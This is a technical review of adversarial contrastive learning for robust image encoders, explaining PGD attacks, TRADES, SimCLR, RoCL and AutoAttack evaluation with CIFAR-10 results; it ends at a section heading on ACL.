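# Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Robust Pretraining Without Labels

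## Contrastive pretraining, adversarial training and the scoring of robustness

Adversarial contrastive learning is a family of methods that use unlabelled images to train image-recognition networks to resist small malicious changes to their input. It combines two older techniques: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image, and adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to make it fail. Standard adversarial training needs a label for every image, while contrastive learning needs none. The combined methods produce an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Anyone with a labelled task can later add a small classifier on top of the encoder.

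Pretraining without labels is useful because robust training needs more images than ordinary training does, and labelled images are much harder to get than unlabelled ones, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*. Earlier work had added unlabelled images to a labelled set, but its robustness fell sharply when only 10% of the labels in a standard benchmark were available. Training with no labels at all has a more basic problem, because the usual attack searches for the change that most increases the network's error on the correct label, and that error can't be computed without a label.

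### Attacks and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers limit the alteration with a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the most that any pixel value may change. Most experiments on these methods use 8/255, which means that no value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

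The main benchmark is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is 32 pixels square. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over 100 classes. STL-10 has ten classes and larger images, with 100,000 unlabelled images but only 5,000 labelled training images. ImageNet has roughly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

Ordinary networks have essentially no defence against attacks at this budget. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) reports that a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, classified 92.82% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly after standard supervised training, but 0.00% of the same images once they were attacked.

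The attack in question is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $L$ the loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, moving every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any change that exceeds the budget back into $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes within the budget. The attack normally starts from a random point inside the budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an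 older and weaker attack, takes a single step from the original image with $\alpha=\epsilon$.

Nobody can check every perturbation to see how close PGD comes to the worst one. Mądry and colleagues instead restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients won't do much better. The clustering is decent evidence about gradient attacks on the networks they trained, but it doesn't show what happens on networks whose gradients are uninformative. Such networks turned out to be a problem for scoring robustness.

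### Training on the worst case

Supervised adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it is:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

The inner maximisation finds the most harmful perturbation $\delta_i$ within the budget for each image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the damage it does. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current batch, replaces the original images with the attacked ones, and updates the weights as in ordinary training. The attack has to be reasonably strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained against single-step FGSM at a large budget, the network overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD.

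Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven PGD steps per update, reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network trained normally. Its accuracy under attack was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. A measured robust accuracy is therefore always an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

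The loss in clean accuracy is typical, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a method around it. They split the error under attack into two parts: images that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, so a permitted change can push them across. They also give a toy example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no mistakes on clean points, but an attacker can make it get every point wrong by pushing each one into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

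Their training method, TRADES, gives each part of the error its own term. Writing $F(x)$ for the classifier's output probabilities, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,L(F(x),y)\;+\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(F(x),F(x'))\right]$$

The first term trains the model to classify clean images accurately. The second penalises any difference between the model's outputs on a clean image and its attacked copy, and $1/\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

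Several of the label-free methods borrow from this loss because the label $y$ doesn't occur in its second term. Zhang and colleagues note this with partly labelled datasets in mind. The second term is no use alone, because a network can minimize it by giving every image the same confident answer, without learning anything. Something has to replace the first term and push different images apart, and contrastive learning is the obvious candidate.

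### SimCLR

Most of this literature starts from SimCLR, the contrastive method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. One training step on a batch of $N$ images goes as follows.

1. Alter each image twice at random, by cropping and resizing, flipping, distorting the colours and blurring. This gives $2N$ views.
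2. Pass every view through the encoder $f$ to get a feature vector $h = f(x)$.
3. Pass $h$ through the projector $g$, a small network with one hidden layer, to get a shorter vector $z = g(h)$, usually with 128 entries.
4. Compare all pairs of views by cosine similarity, $\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=u^\top v/(\|u\|\|v\|)$, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths.
5. For views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, compute the loss below, average it over all such pairs, and update $f$ and $g$ together.

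$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over all the other $2N-1$ views in the batch. This is ordinary cross-entropy for a multiple-choice problem: given view $i$, pick out the view that comes from the same image. The name for this task is instance discrimination. The $2(N-1)$ views of other images are called negatives, and a batch of 512 images supplies 1,022 of them per pair. They prevent the collapse to a constant output that would sink TRADES's second term on its own. (BYOL, a relative of SimCLR, manages without negatives by training against a slowly changing copy of the encoder.)

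The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the hardest negatives dominate. At a low temperature, nearly all of the loss comes from the few negatives most similar to view $i$, while a high temperature spreads it more evenly. On ImageNet, a linear classifier on SimCLR features scored 64.4% with $\tau=0.1$, but only 59.7% with 0.05 and 58.0% with 1.

The alterations have to be severe, because a network can solve the matching task by shortcuts. Two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms alone can distinguish images. With any single type of alteration, the network could match views almost perfectly and still learn poor features. Adding strong colour distortion to cropping removes the shortcut. When the distortion was increased from one eighth of the default strength to the full default, SimCLR's linear accuracy on ImageNet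 rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a supervised network given the same alterations fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. Contrastive learning benefits from stronger alterations than supervised training does, and a method that combines it with adversarial training has to account for that difference.

The projector is discarded after pretraining. A classifier that reads $h$ scores more than ten points higher than one that reads $z$, because the loss pushes $z$ to discard whatever the alterations change. In one experiment that included random rotations in pretraining, a small network could recover an image's rotation with 67.6% accuracy from $h$ but only 25.6% from $z$, where guessing gives 25%. Discarding the projector creates a mismatch in robust pretraining, because the loss and usually the attack act on $z$, while the classifier tested afterward reads $h$.

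### Clean contrastive features are not robust

Training a network to be invariant to crops and colour shifts does not make it robust to adversarial changes of 8/255 per pixel. Kim and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear classifier on top. Its accuracy was 91.25% on clean images, not far behind the supervised network, but 0.63% under PGD. A larger ResNet-50 did better on clean images (92.69%) and worse under attack (0.07%). Supervised adversarial training of the ResNet-18 gave 81.63% on clean images and 44.50% under PGD, and TRADES gave 77.03% and 48.01%.

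The likely explanation is that augmentation samples changes at random, so training on it controls only the average case. PGD searches 3,072 pixel values for the most harmful combination, which random sampling will almost never find.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, attribute part of adversarial fragility to features that change sharply when the input changes slightly. Contrastive learning already trains features to stay similar when the input changes, so a natural fix is to include worst-case perturbations among those changes.

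### Three accuracies

Papers on these methods report up to three accuracy measures. Standard accuracy (SA) is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. PGD accuracy (RA) is the share it classifies correctly under a PGD attack, with 20 steps unless stated otherwise. AutoAttack accuracy (AA) is the share it classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) proposed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

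The third number exists because PGD can fail without anyone noticing. Croce and Hein blame both the fixed step size, which the user has to choose and which strongly affects the result, and the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying a classifier's raw output scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it pushes the probability of the predicted class almost to 1. The gradient then rounds to zero, so PGD stalls with no direction to follow and the model looks robust.

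AutoAttack runs four different attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of an improved PGD that starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, halves the step when progress slows, and resumes from the best point found. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class by another gap between scores, so that rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients.

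Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models without random components and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of them. The gap was more than ten points for 13 models. One of the models kept 79.67% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 40.22% against all four attacks together. Accuracy fell much less below the reported figures for plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, and from 56.43% to 53.08% for TRADES.

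A drop of about three points is therefore normal even for a sound defence, and the size of the drop varies from model to model. If one pretraining method leads another by a point or two when tested only with PGD, that lead could easily disappear under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein proposed the ensemble as a minimum test, and it has since become the usual one. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences that lists each one's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate.

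### Where the labels come back in

Measuring robust accuracy requires class predictions, but an encoder outputs only features, so every evaluation adds a stage that uses labels after pretraining. "Without labels" therefore refers only to the encoder's pretraining. The encoder $f$ has weights $\theta_e$, and the linear classifier $\phi$ on top of it has weights $\theta_c$. Three evaluation protocols are in common use.

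Standard linear finetuning (SLF) freezes the encoder and fits the classifier on clean labelled images:

$$\min_{\theta_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ L(\phi(f(x)),y)$$

This stage uses no attacked images, so any accuracy that survives an attack must come from pretraining. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use SLF as their main measure for a similar reason. SLF may even understate an encoder's robustness, because a classifier fitted on clean images can rely on the more fragile features.

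Adversarial linear finetuning (ALF), which Kim and colleagues proposed under the name robust linear evaluation, also freezes the encoder but fits the classifier on attacked images:

$$\min_{\theta_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\phi(f(x+\delta)),y)\right]$$

Training with labels can now increase the weight on the encoder's more robust features, but it can't create new ones. The robustness score therefore depends on both stages, though still mostly on pretraining.

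Adversarial full finetuning (AFF) minimises the same quantity over $\theta_c$ and $\theta_e$ together. This is supervised adversarial training starting from pretrained weights, so the relevant baseline is the same training from random weights. The remaining combination, full finetuning on clean images, is rare in this literature because it doesn't produce a robust model.

The best evidence on how much each of these choices contributes comes from the methods that came just before contrastive ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness* (2020), were the first to build general-purpose robust pretrained models, using hand-made tasks whose answers come from the image itself. In Rotation, the network predicts which multiple of 90 degrees the image has been rotated by. In Jigsaw it predicts how the patches have been shuffled, and in Selfie it picks the patch that belongs in a masked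 spot. Each task has a right answer and therefore a loss, so PGD can be applied directly. The team pretrained on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks, then finetuned in several ways. Their partial finetuning freezes only the first three blocks of a ResNet-50 and trains the rest from scratch, so the labelled stage trains much more of the network than it would under SLF or ALF.

| Pretraining | Finetuning with labels | PGD accuracy, Selfie | PGD accuracy, Rotation | PGD accuracy, Jigsaw |
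|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full, attacked images (AFF) | 47.22% | 47.22% | 47.22% |
| Clean images | Full, attacked images (AFF) | 50.42% | 50.95% | 50.94% |
| Attacked images | Full, attacked images (AFF) | 51.05% | 50.40% | 49.61% |
| Attacked images | Partial, clean images | 6.30% | 18.22% | 2.68% |
| Attacked images | Partial, attacked images | 37.65% | 45.10% | 32.59% |
| Attacked images | Full, clean images | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

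The second and third rows matter most. After AFF, pretraining of any kind adds two to four points, and including attacks in the pretraining makes almost no difference. For Rotation and Jigsaw, clean pretraining came out slightly ahead. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial finetuning supplies most of the robustness and that robust pretraining mainly speeds it up. Even the speed-up seems to come mostly from pretraining in general, since finetuning took 99 epochs (passes through the data) from random weights, 45 to 60 after clean pretraining and 46 to 50 after robust pretraining. A good AFF score is thus weak evidence that an encoder was robust before finetuning. The two partial-finetuning rows test the encoder more directly, and the robustness they show is modest. With clean labelled images, the best of the three tasks kept 18.22% accuracy under attack. Full finetuning on clean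 images removed all the robustness gained in pretraining.

Work on contrastive methods aimed to improve on these results, usually with Selfie as the baseline. The gain from Selfie pretraining depended heavily on the finetuning recipe. Chen, Liu and colleagues measured a gain of 3.83 points from robust Selfie pretraining over random weights. Jiang and colleagues, who finetuned a ResNet-18 with the TRADES loss, measured a gain of 0.47 points, from 49.36% to 49.83%. They criticised such tasks as ad hoc, and Chen, Kornblith and colleagues had already argued that features learned from hand-designed tasks generalise less well. On ImageNet, a linear classifier on features from rotation prediction reached 55.4% with an 86-million-parameter network, while SimCLR reached 69.3% with a 24-million-parameter network.

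## Attacks that need no labels, and how RoCL trains on them

Instance discrimination has a correct answer, as Rotation and Jigsaw do, so PGD can attack it without labels. Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), which Kim and colleagues published in 2020, trains an encoder against such attacks. They described it as the first attempt to train a robust network without any labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) had argued that robustness depends on how smoothly a classifier behaves around natural images, and that unlabelled images are enough to estimate this smoothness. Its method still needed some labelled images, which it used to assign labels to the unlabelled ones.

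### Deriving the attack

Since the contrastive loss is already a cross-entropy, Ho and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, could write it as the loss of an ordinary classifier. An ordinary classifier has one weight vector $w_k$ per class and gives class $k$ a probability proportional to $\exp(w_k^\top z)$. Now let $z_i$ be the projector's output for one view of image $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $z'_k$ be the same for the other view of image $k$. Then

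$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i^\top z'_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_i^\top z'_k/\tau)} \;=\; -\log\frac{\exp(w_i^\top z_i)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k^\top z_i)},\qquad w_k = z'_k/\tau$$

On the right, every image in the batch is its own class, and the other views do the job of the classifier's last layer.

PGD needs only a loss with a gradient, so this one can replace the loss on the label. Write $t$ and $t'$ for two random alterations, so that $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$ are two views of image $x$. The attack starts from $t(x)$ and repeats

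$$t(x)^{i+1} = \Pi_{B(t(x),\epsilon)}\Big(t(x)^{i} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{t(x)^i}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}(t(x)^{i},\{t'(x)\},\{t(x)_{\mathrm{neg}}\})\big)\Big)$$

where $B(t(x),\epsilon)$ is the set of images within the budget of $t(x)$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}$ takes a view, its positives and its negatives, in that order. The sign, the step and the projection are the same as in supervised PGD. Kim and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 0.007 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, a little under 2/255 each.

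The loss now depends on the rest of the batch, so the same view would get a different perturbation in a different batch. The gradient also runs back through the projector, which supervised attacks don't have. Because the attack starts from an altered view, it perturbs a new crop and colouring of every image on each pass through the data, which makes the attacks more varied than if they started from the original.

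Kim and colleagues call this an instance-wise attack. A conference reviewer of their paper found the name puzzling because ordinary attacks also compute a separate perturbation for each image. The difference is that this attack makes the network mistake the image's identity rather than its class.

Ho and Vasconcelos built a label-free attack in the same year to create harder training examples and so learn better features. They said explicitly that they weren't after robustness. Their attack takes a single FGSM step and perturbs the views that serve as classifier weights, so each perturbation enters the loss of every image in the batch.

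### A worked example

Take a temperature of 0.5 and a batch small enough to leave only two negatives. Before the attack, the view has similarity 0.9 to its positive and 0.1 and 0.2 to the negatives. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.9/0.5}}{e^{0.9/0.5}+e^{0.1/0.5}+e^{0.2/0.5}} = -\log\frac{6.05}{6.05+1.22+1.49}\approx 0.37$$

The network gives the correct image a probability of 0.69. Suppose the attack changes the three similarities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. The loss becomes

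$$-\log\frac{e^{0.3/0.5}}{e^{0.3/0.5}+e^{0.6/0.5}+e^{0.2/0.5}} = -\log\frac{1.82}{1.82+3.32+1.49}\approx 1.29$$

The correct image now has a probability of 0.27 and the first negative has 0.50, so the network matches the view to the wrong image. Its loss is also higher than the 1.10 that random guessing among three images would give.

An attack that only lowered the similarity to the positive would do less damage. If that similarity fell to 0.3 while the two negatives stayed at 0.1 and 0.2, the loss would be 0.91, and the positive would still be the most probable of the three images.

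The gradient has a simple form in terms of the similarities. If $p_+$ is the probability of the positive and $p_k$ that of negative $k$, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_+} = -\frac{1-p_+}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k} = \frac{p_k}{\tau}$$

In the example, these are −0.62 for the positive and 0.28 and 0.34 for the negatives. The attack raises the loss most by moving the view away from its partner. How far each similarity moves depends on the encoder.

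Using only two negatives makes the attack look more focused on particular images than it is in practice. With a thousand negatives of similarity near zero, the positive in the clean example would have a probability of only 0.6%, and the attack would pull the view towards all thousand negatives, somewhat more strongly towards the nearest. A real instance-wise attack mostly pushes a view away from its own image and towards other images in general, with no particular one as its target. Later work tried to fix this weakness.

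### One training step, line by line

RoCL puts this attack inside SimCLR's training loop.

1. Take a batch of 512 images and draw two random alterations for each, which gives the clean views $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$. The alterations are SimCLR's, without the blurring.
2. Run the seven attack steps on $t(x)$, with $t'(x)$ as the positive and views of other images as negatives. The result is the adversarial view $t(x)^{adv}$.
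3. Pass all three views through the encoder and the projector.
4. Compute the contrastive loss for $t(x)$, counting both $t'(x)$ and $t(x)^{adv}$ as positives.
5. Compute a second contrastive loss for $t(x)^{adv}$, with $t'(x)$ as its only positive, multiply it by a weight $\lambda$ and add it.
6. Update the encoder and the projector to lower the total.

Training runs for 1,000 epochs. Only one of the two clean views comes under attack, whereas ACL attacks both.

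With several positives the contrastive loss sums over them inside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}(x,\{x_{\mathrm{pos}}\},\{x_{\mathrm{neg}}\}) = -\log\frac{\sum_{\mathrm{pos}}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_{\mathrm{pos}})/\tau)}{\sum_{\mathrm{pos}}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_{\mathrm{pos}})/\tau)+\sum_{\mathrm{neg}}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_{\mathrm{neg}})/\tau)}$$

The objective in steps 4 and 5 is then

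$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RoCL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x),\{t'(x),\,t(x)^{adv}\},\{t(x)_{\mathrm{neg}}\}\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RoCL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x)^{adv},\{t'(x)\},\{t(x)_{\mathrm{neg}}\}\big)$$

RoCL's published objective has two terms, and its published attack uses the full contrastive loss. Zhang and colleagues later gave a fair but simplified summary of RoCL as three contrastive losses among three positive samples, with an attack on cosine distance.

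Because the positives are summed inside the logarithm, the pull on each one is proportional to $\exp(\mathrm{sim}/\tau)$, and the closest positive gets the strongest pull. If $t(x)$ has similarity 0.9 to its clean partner and 0.3 to the adversarial view, then at $\tau = 0.5$ the clean partner gets a pull 3.3 times as strong, even though the adversarial view needs more correction. In the $\lambda$ term, the adversarial view has only one positive, so no closer positive can dominate the gradient.

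That would be a good reason for having the term, but Kim and colleagues set $\lambda$ to only 1/256. They didn't explain why they included the term, and one reviewer complained about this. In shorter runs of 500 epochs, PGD accuracy rose from 35.12% to 38.05% as $\lambda$ fell from 1/16 to 1/256, then slipped to 37.24% at 1/512. The choice of clean view inside the term also affected the result. Contrasting the adversarial view with $t'(x)$ gave 36.71%, while contrasting it with $t(x)$, the view it came from, gave 29.97%. A difference of almost seven points is odd for a term with such a small weight. Their released training command uses $t'(x)$ both in this term and in the attack.

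Larger batches, which usually help contrastive learning, didn't help either. PGD accuracy was 38.05% with 512 images per batch and 34.98% with 1,024, though the best $\lambda$ also shifts with the batch size.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without labels, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier on clean images (SLF) or attacked ones (ALF). All the robust models below trained on attacks that limit the change per pixel to 8/255. The last four columns use other limits. An $\ell_2$ attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and an $\ell_1$ attack limits the sum of all the absolute changes.

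| Model | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.25 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_1$, 7.84 | $\ell_1$, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63% | 44.50% | 72.26% | 59.26% | 66.74% | 55.74% |
| TRADES | 77.03% | 48.01% | 68.07% | 57.93% | 62.93% | 53.79% |
| SimCLR, SLF | 91.25% | 0.63% | 15.3% | 2.08% | 41.49% | 25.76% |
| RoCL, SLF | 83.71% | 40.27% | 66.39% | 63.82% | 79.21% | 76.17% |
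| RoCL, ALF | 80.43% | 47.69% | 68.30% | 66.19% | 77.31% | 75.05% |

The 40.27% is the important figure because that robustness comes from pretraining alone. The encoder learned only to match views of the same image, yet it has most of the robustness of a network trained with 50,000 labels. Training on attacked labelled images under ALF raises the score to 47.69%, three points above supervised adversarial training and just below TRADES.

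RoCL's lead over supervised adversarial training depends on the network. With a ResNet-50, RoCL scored 43.56% under SLF and 45.33% under ALF, below both supervised adversarial training (46.76%) and TRADES (53.49%). With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, RoCL scored 19.31% under SLF, slightly below supervised adversarial training's 20.09%, but 26.27% under ALF.

Strong augmentation doesn't explain the result. When Kim and colleagues trained TRADES with the same crops and colour changes, its PGD accuracy fell from 48.01% to 42.71%. Using 100 attack steps instead of 20 also made little difference, as RoCL still scored 39.74%. Other groups have roughly reproduced the SLF figure. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (Yu, Lou et al., 2022) reports 38.98%, and *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* (Kim, Ha et al., 2022) reports 42.89%. RoCL scores much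 lower under AutoAttack.

The original paper's appendix reports that RoCL kept 77.35% accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack, another standard gradient attack. That figure looks wrong because it is close to RoCL's accuracy on clean images, whereas PGD more than halves the accuracy. The attack was probably configured too weakly to test the network's robustness.

Results after full adversarial finetuning (AFF) are mixed. Starting from RoCL's weights, adversarial training reached 40.77%, below the 44.50% it reached from random weights, and TRADES reached 43.85% instead of 48.01%. Keeping a contrastive loss during adversarial training raised the score to 49.66%, with a surprisingly high clean accuracy of 91.34%. Yu and colleagues got a more favourable result from plain AFF, with 50.54% after RoCL against 47.41% for supervised adversarial training. As with the Selfie task, the finetuning method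 seems to matter about as much as the pretraining.

### Unseen attacks, borrowed attacks and new datasets

RoCL looks strongest against attacks it never trained on. Under SLF, it beats both supervised methods by 12 to 22 points at both $\ell_1$ limits. It also beats them at the larger $\ell_2$ limit but trails them at the smaller one. Kim and colleagues concluded that keeping an image's identity stable under perturbation is a more fundamental defence than protecting its label.

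These attacks may just not have worked very well. Doubling the $\ell_2$ limit lowered accuracy by 13 points for supervised adversarial training and by less than three for RoCL. Under the smaller $\ell_1$ attack, even the undefended SimCLR encoder kept 41.49% accuracy. A robust network or a stalled attack would produce RoCL's flat scores, and only stronger attacks at the same limits could show which one did.

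Kim and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, which an attacker computes on one network and uses on another. RoCL kept 66.76% accuracy on images made to fool the supervised adversarially trained network, while TRADES kept 60.73%. They also ran the instance-wise attack on RoCL and fed the resulting images to the supervised network, which kept 47.25%. That is almost as low as its accuracy under direct PGD, although the attack had no access to its weights or to any label. However, doubling the budget to 16/255 left the accuracy at 47.42%, while all the transfer attacks on the two supervised networks except the instance-wise one got much stronger. Something besides the perturbation may therefore be lowering the accuracy, perhaps the random alterations that normally come before the instance-wise attack. This makes the result weaker evidence that losing an image's identity and losing its class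 are much the same thing.

To test transfer, they froze an encoder pretrained on one CIFAR dataset and fitted a linear classifier on the other. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, RoCL scored 73.93% on clean images and 18.62% under PGD, compared with published figures of 72.05% and 17.70% for a larger network with supervised robust pretraining. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, RoCL scored 45.84% and 15.33%, compared with 41.59% and 11.63% for the larger network.

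Still, 18.62% is less than half of what the same method reaches on CIFAR-10 when it pretrains on CIFAR-10 itself, while clean accuracy drops by only ten points. Most of the robustness seems tied to the images the encoder saw during pretraining, even though both datasets contain small photographs and one reviewer thought them too similar for a proper transfer test.

### Smoothing over random transformations

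RoCL trains differently altered copies of an image to have similar features, and Kim and colleagues tried to exploit this at test time as well. Their transformation-smoothed classifier alters the test image at random 30 times, averages the features and classifies the average:

$$S(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,l_c(f(t(x)))\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of alterations and $l_c$ is the linear classifier's score for class $c$. The idea comes from randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over randomly noised copies of the input. Clean accuracy rose from 83.71% to 84.11%, and accuracy on adversarial images generated against the supervised network rose by 0.10 points.

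Random transformations at test time can make a network look more robust than it is. Ordinary PGD computes its gradient for one draw of the transformations, but the classifier then uses another, so the perturbation is less effective. A reviewer asked for the standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over many random transformations at every step to raise the loss of the averaged prediction.

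The smoothed classifier kept 33.24% accuracy under EoT, compared with 40.27% for the plain classifier under PGD. The attacks differ, so the seven-point gap is only approximate, but an attacker who knows about the smoothing can easily bypass it. Smoothing improves accuracy on clean images by less than half a point, which hardly makes up for this weakness.

### Which loss the attack should maximise

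Kim and colleagues tried four losses for the attack, trained an encoder with each, and tested it with a linear classifier.

| Loss the attack maximises | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 83.71% | 40.27% |
| Mean squared error | 88.35% | 40.12% |
| Manhattan distance | 84.40% | 21.05% |
| Cosine distance | 73.49% | 9.30% |

Attacks generated with the contrastive loss led to 0.15 points more robust accuracy than those generated with mean squared error, which is too small a difference to mean anything. They also led to almost five points less clean accuracy. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* still concludes that the contrastive loss works best. Mean squared error ignores the negatives, so an attack evidently doesn't need them to be useful in training.

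The cosine result is harder to interpret. For vectors of length 1, squared distance equals $2-2\cos$, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the two attacks would be identical on normalised outputs. The 31-point gap must therefore come from the lengths of the vectors, which don't affect cosine similarity, or from some other difference in the implementation.

In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained robust encoders with a PGD attack that minimises cosine similarity, as did Zhang and colleagues. The 9.30% comes from one combination of attack and training loss, so it doesn't show that cosine attacks fail in general.

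Kim, Ha and colleagues suggest that attacks without negatives may often be weak because any direction away from the positive raises the loss, so the perturbed view can end up somewhere random in feature space, far from any boundary between classes. Their method, TARO, chooses a target for the attack. It scores the other images in the batch by their similarity to the attacked image and by the entropy of their outputs, a measure of uncertainty. PGD then moves the view towards the image with the highest score. For aeroplane pictures, about a third of the chosen targets were birds or ships, the classes that a supervised robust network most often confuses with aeroplanes.

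RoCL's attack already uses negatives, so targeting replaces only the part of the attack loss that concerns the positive. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.89% to 43.45% with random targets and to 45.37% with chosen ones. The gain under AutoAttack was less than one percentage point. Training on untargeted attacks does seem to make RoCL less robust, but not by much.

### When the positive looks like another image

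A successful attack creates a conflict in the next training step. In the worked example, the adversarial view has similarity 0.6 to a negative and 0.3 to its own partner. RoCL then pulls the clean view towards the adversarial one, and so towards the negative, while the same loss pushes the clean view away from that negative. Yu and colleagues call this identity confusion. A crop or a colour change rarely causes it, because neither is designed to make one image resemble another.

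One of their remedies is to let the adversarial view do most of the moving. They split the similarity between a clean output $z_i$ and an adversarial output $z_j$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z_i,z_j)=\alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z_i,z_j)+(1-\alpha)\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z_j,z_i)$$

In $\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(a,b)$ the gradient flows only through $a$, so training moves $a$ towards a fixed $b$. Setting $\alpha$ (not the attack's step size) to 0.5 gives the usual symmetric loss, and lower values make the clean view move less. In a simplified model with two clean views and one adversarial view, values below 0.5 generally improved both accuracies, though performance dropped again below 0.2. At $\alpha=1$, where only the clean view moves, all the images collapsed to a single point. This setting is extreme, but the collapse is consistent with the claim that adversarial views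 pull clean ones towards other images.

Their other remedy gives extra weight to negative pairs with high similarity, so training pushes an adversarial view away most strongly from the images it has moved closest to. In their rerun of RoCL on CIFAR-10, the asymmetric similarity alone raised clean accuracy from 83.84% to 87.63% and PGD accuracy from 38.98% to 41.46%. Both changes together gave 85.69% and 42.96%. On CIFAR-100, both changes raised PGD accuracy from 18.49% to 22.54%. The attack was the same throughout, so RoCL had been losing up to about four points of PGD accuracy by treating the adversarial view like any other positive.

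## Attacked and clean branches in ACL

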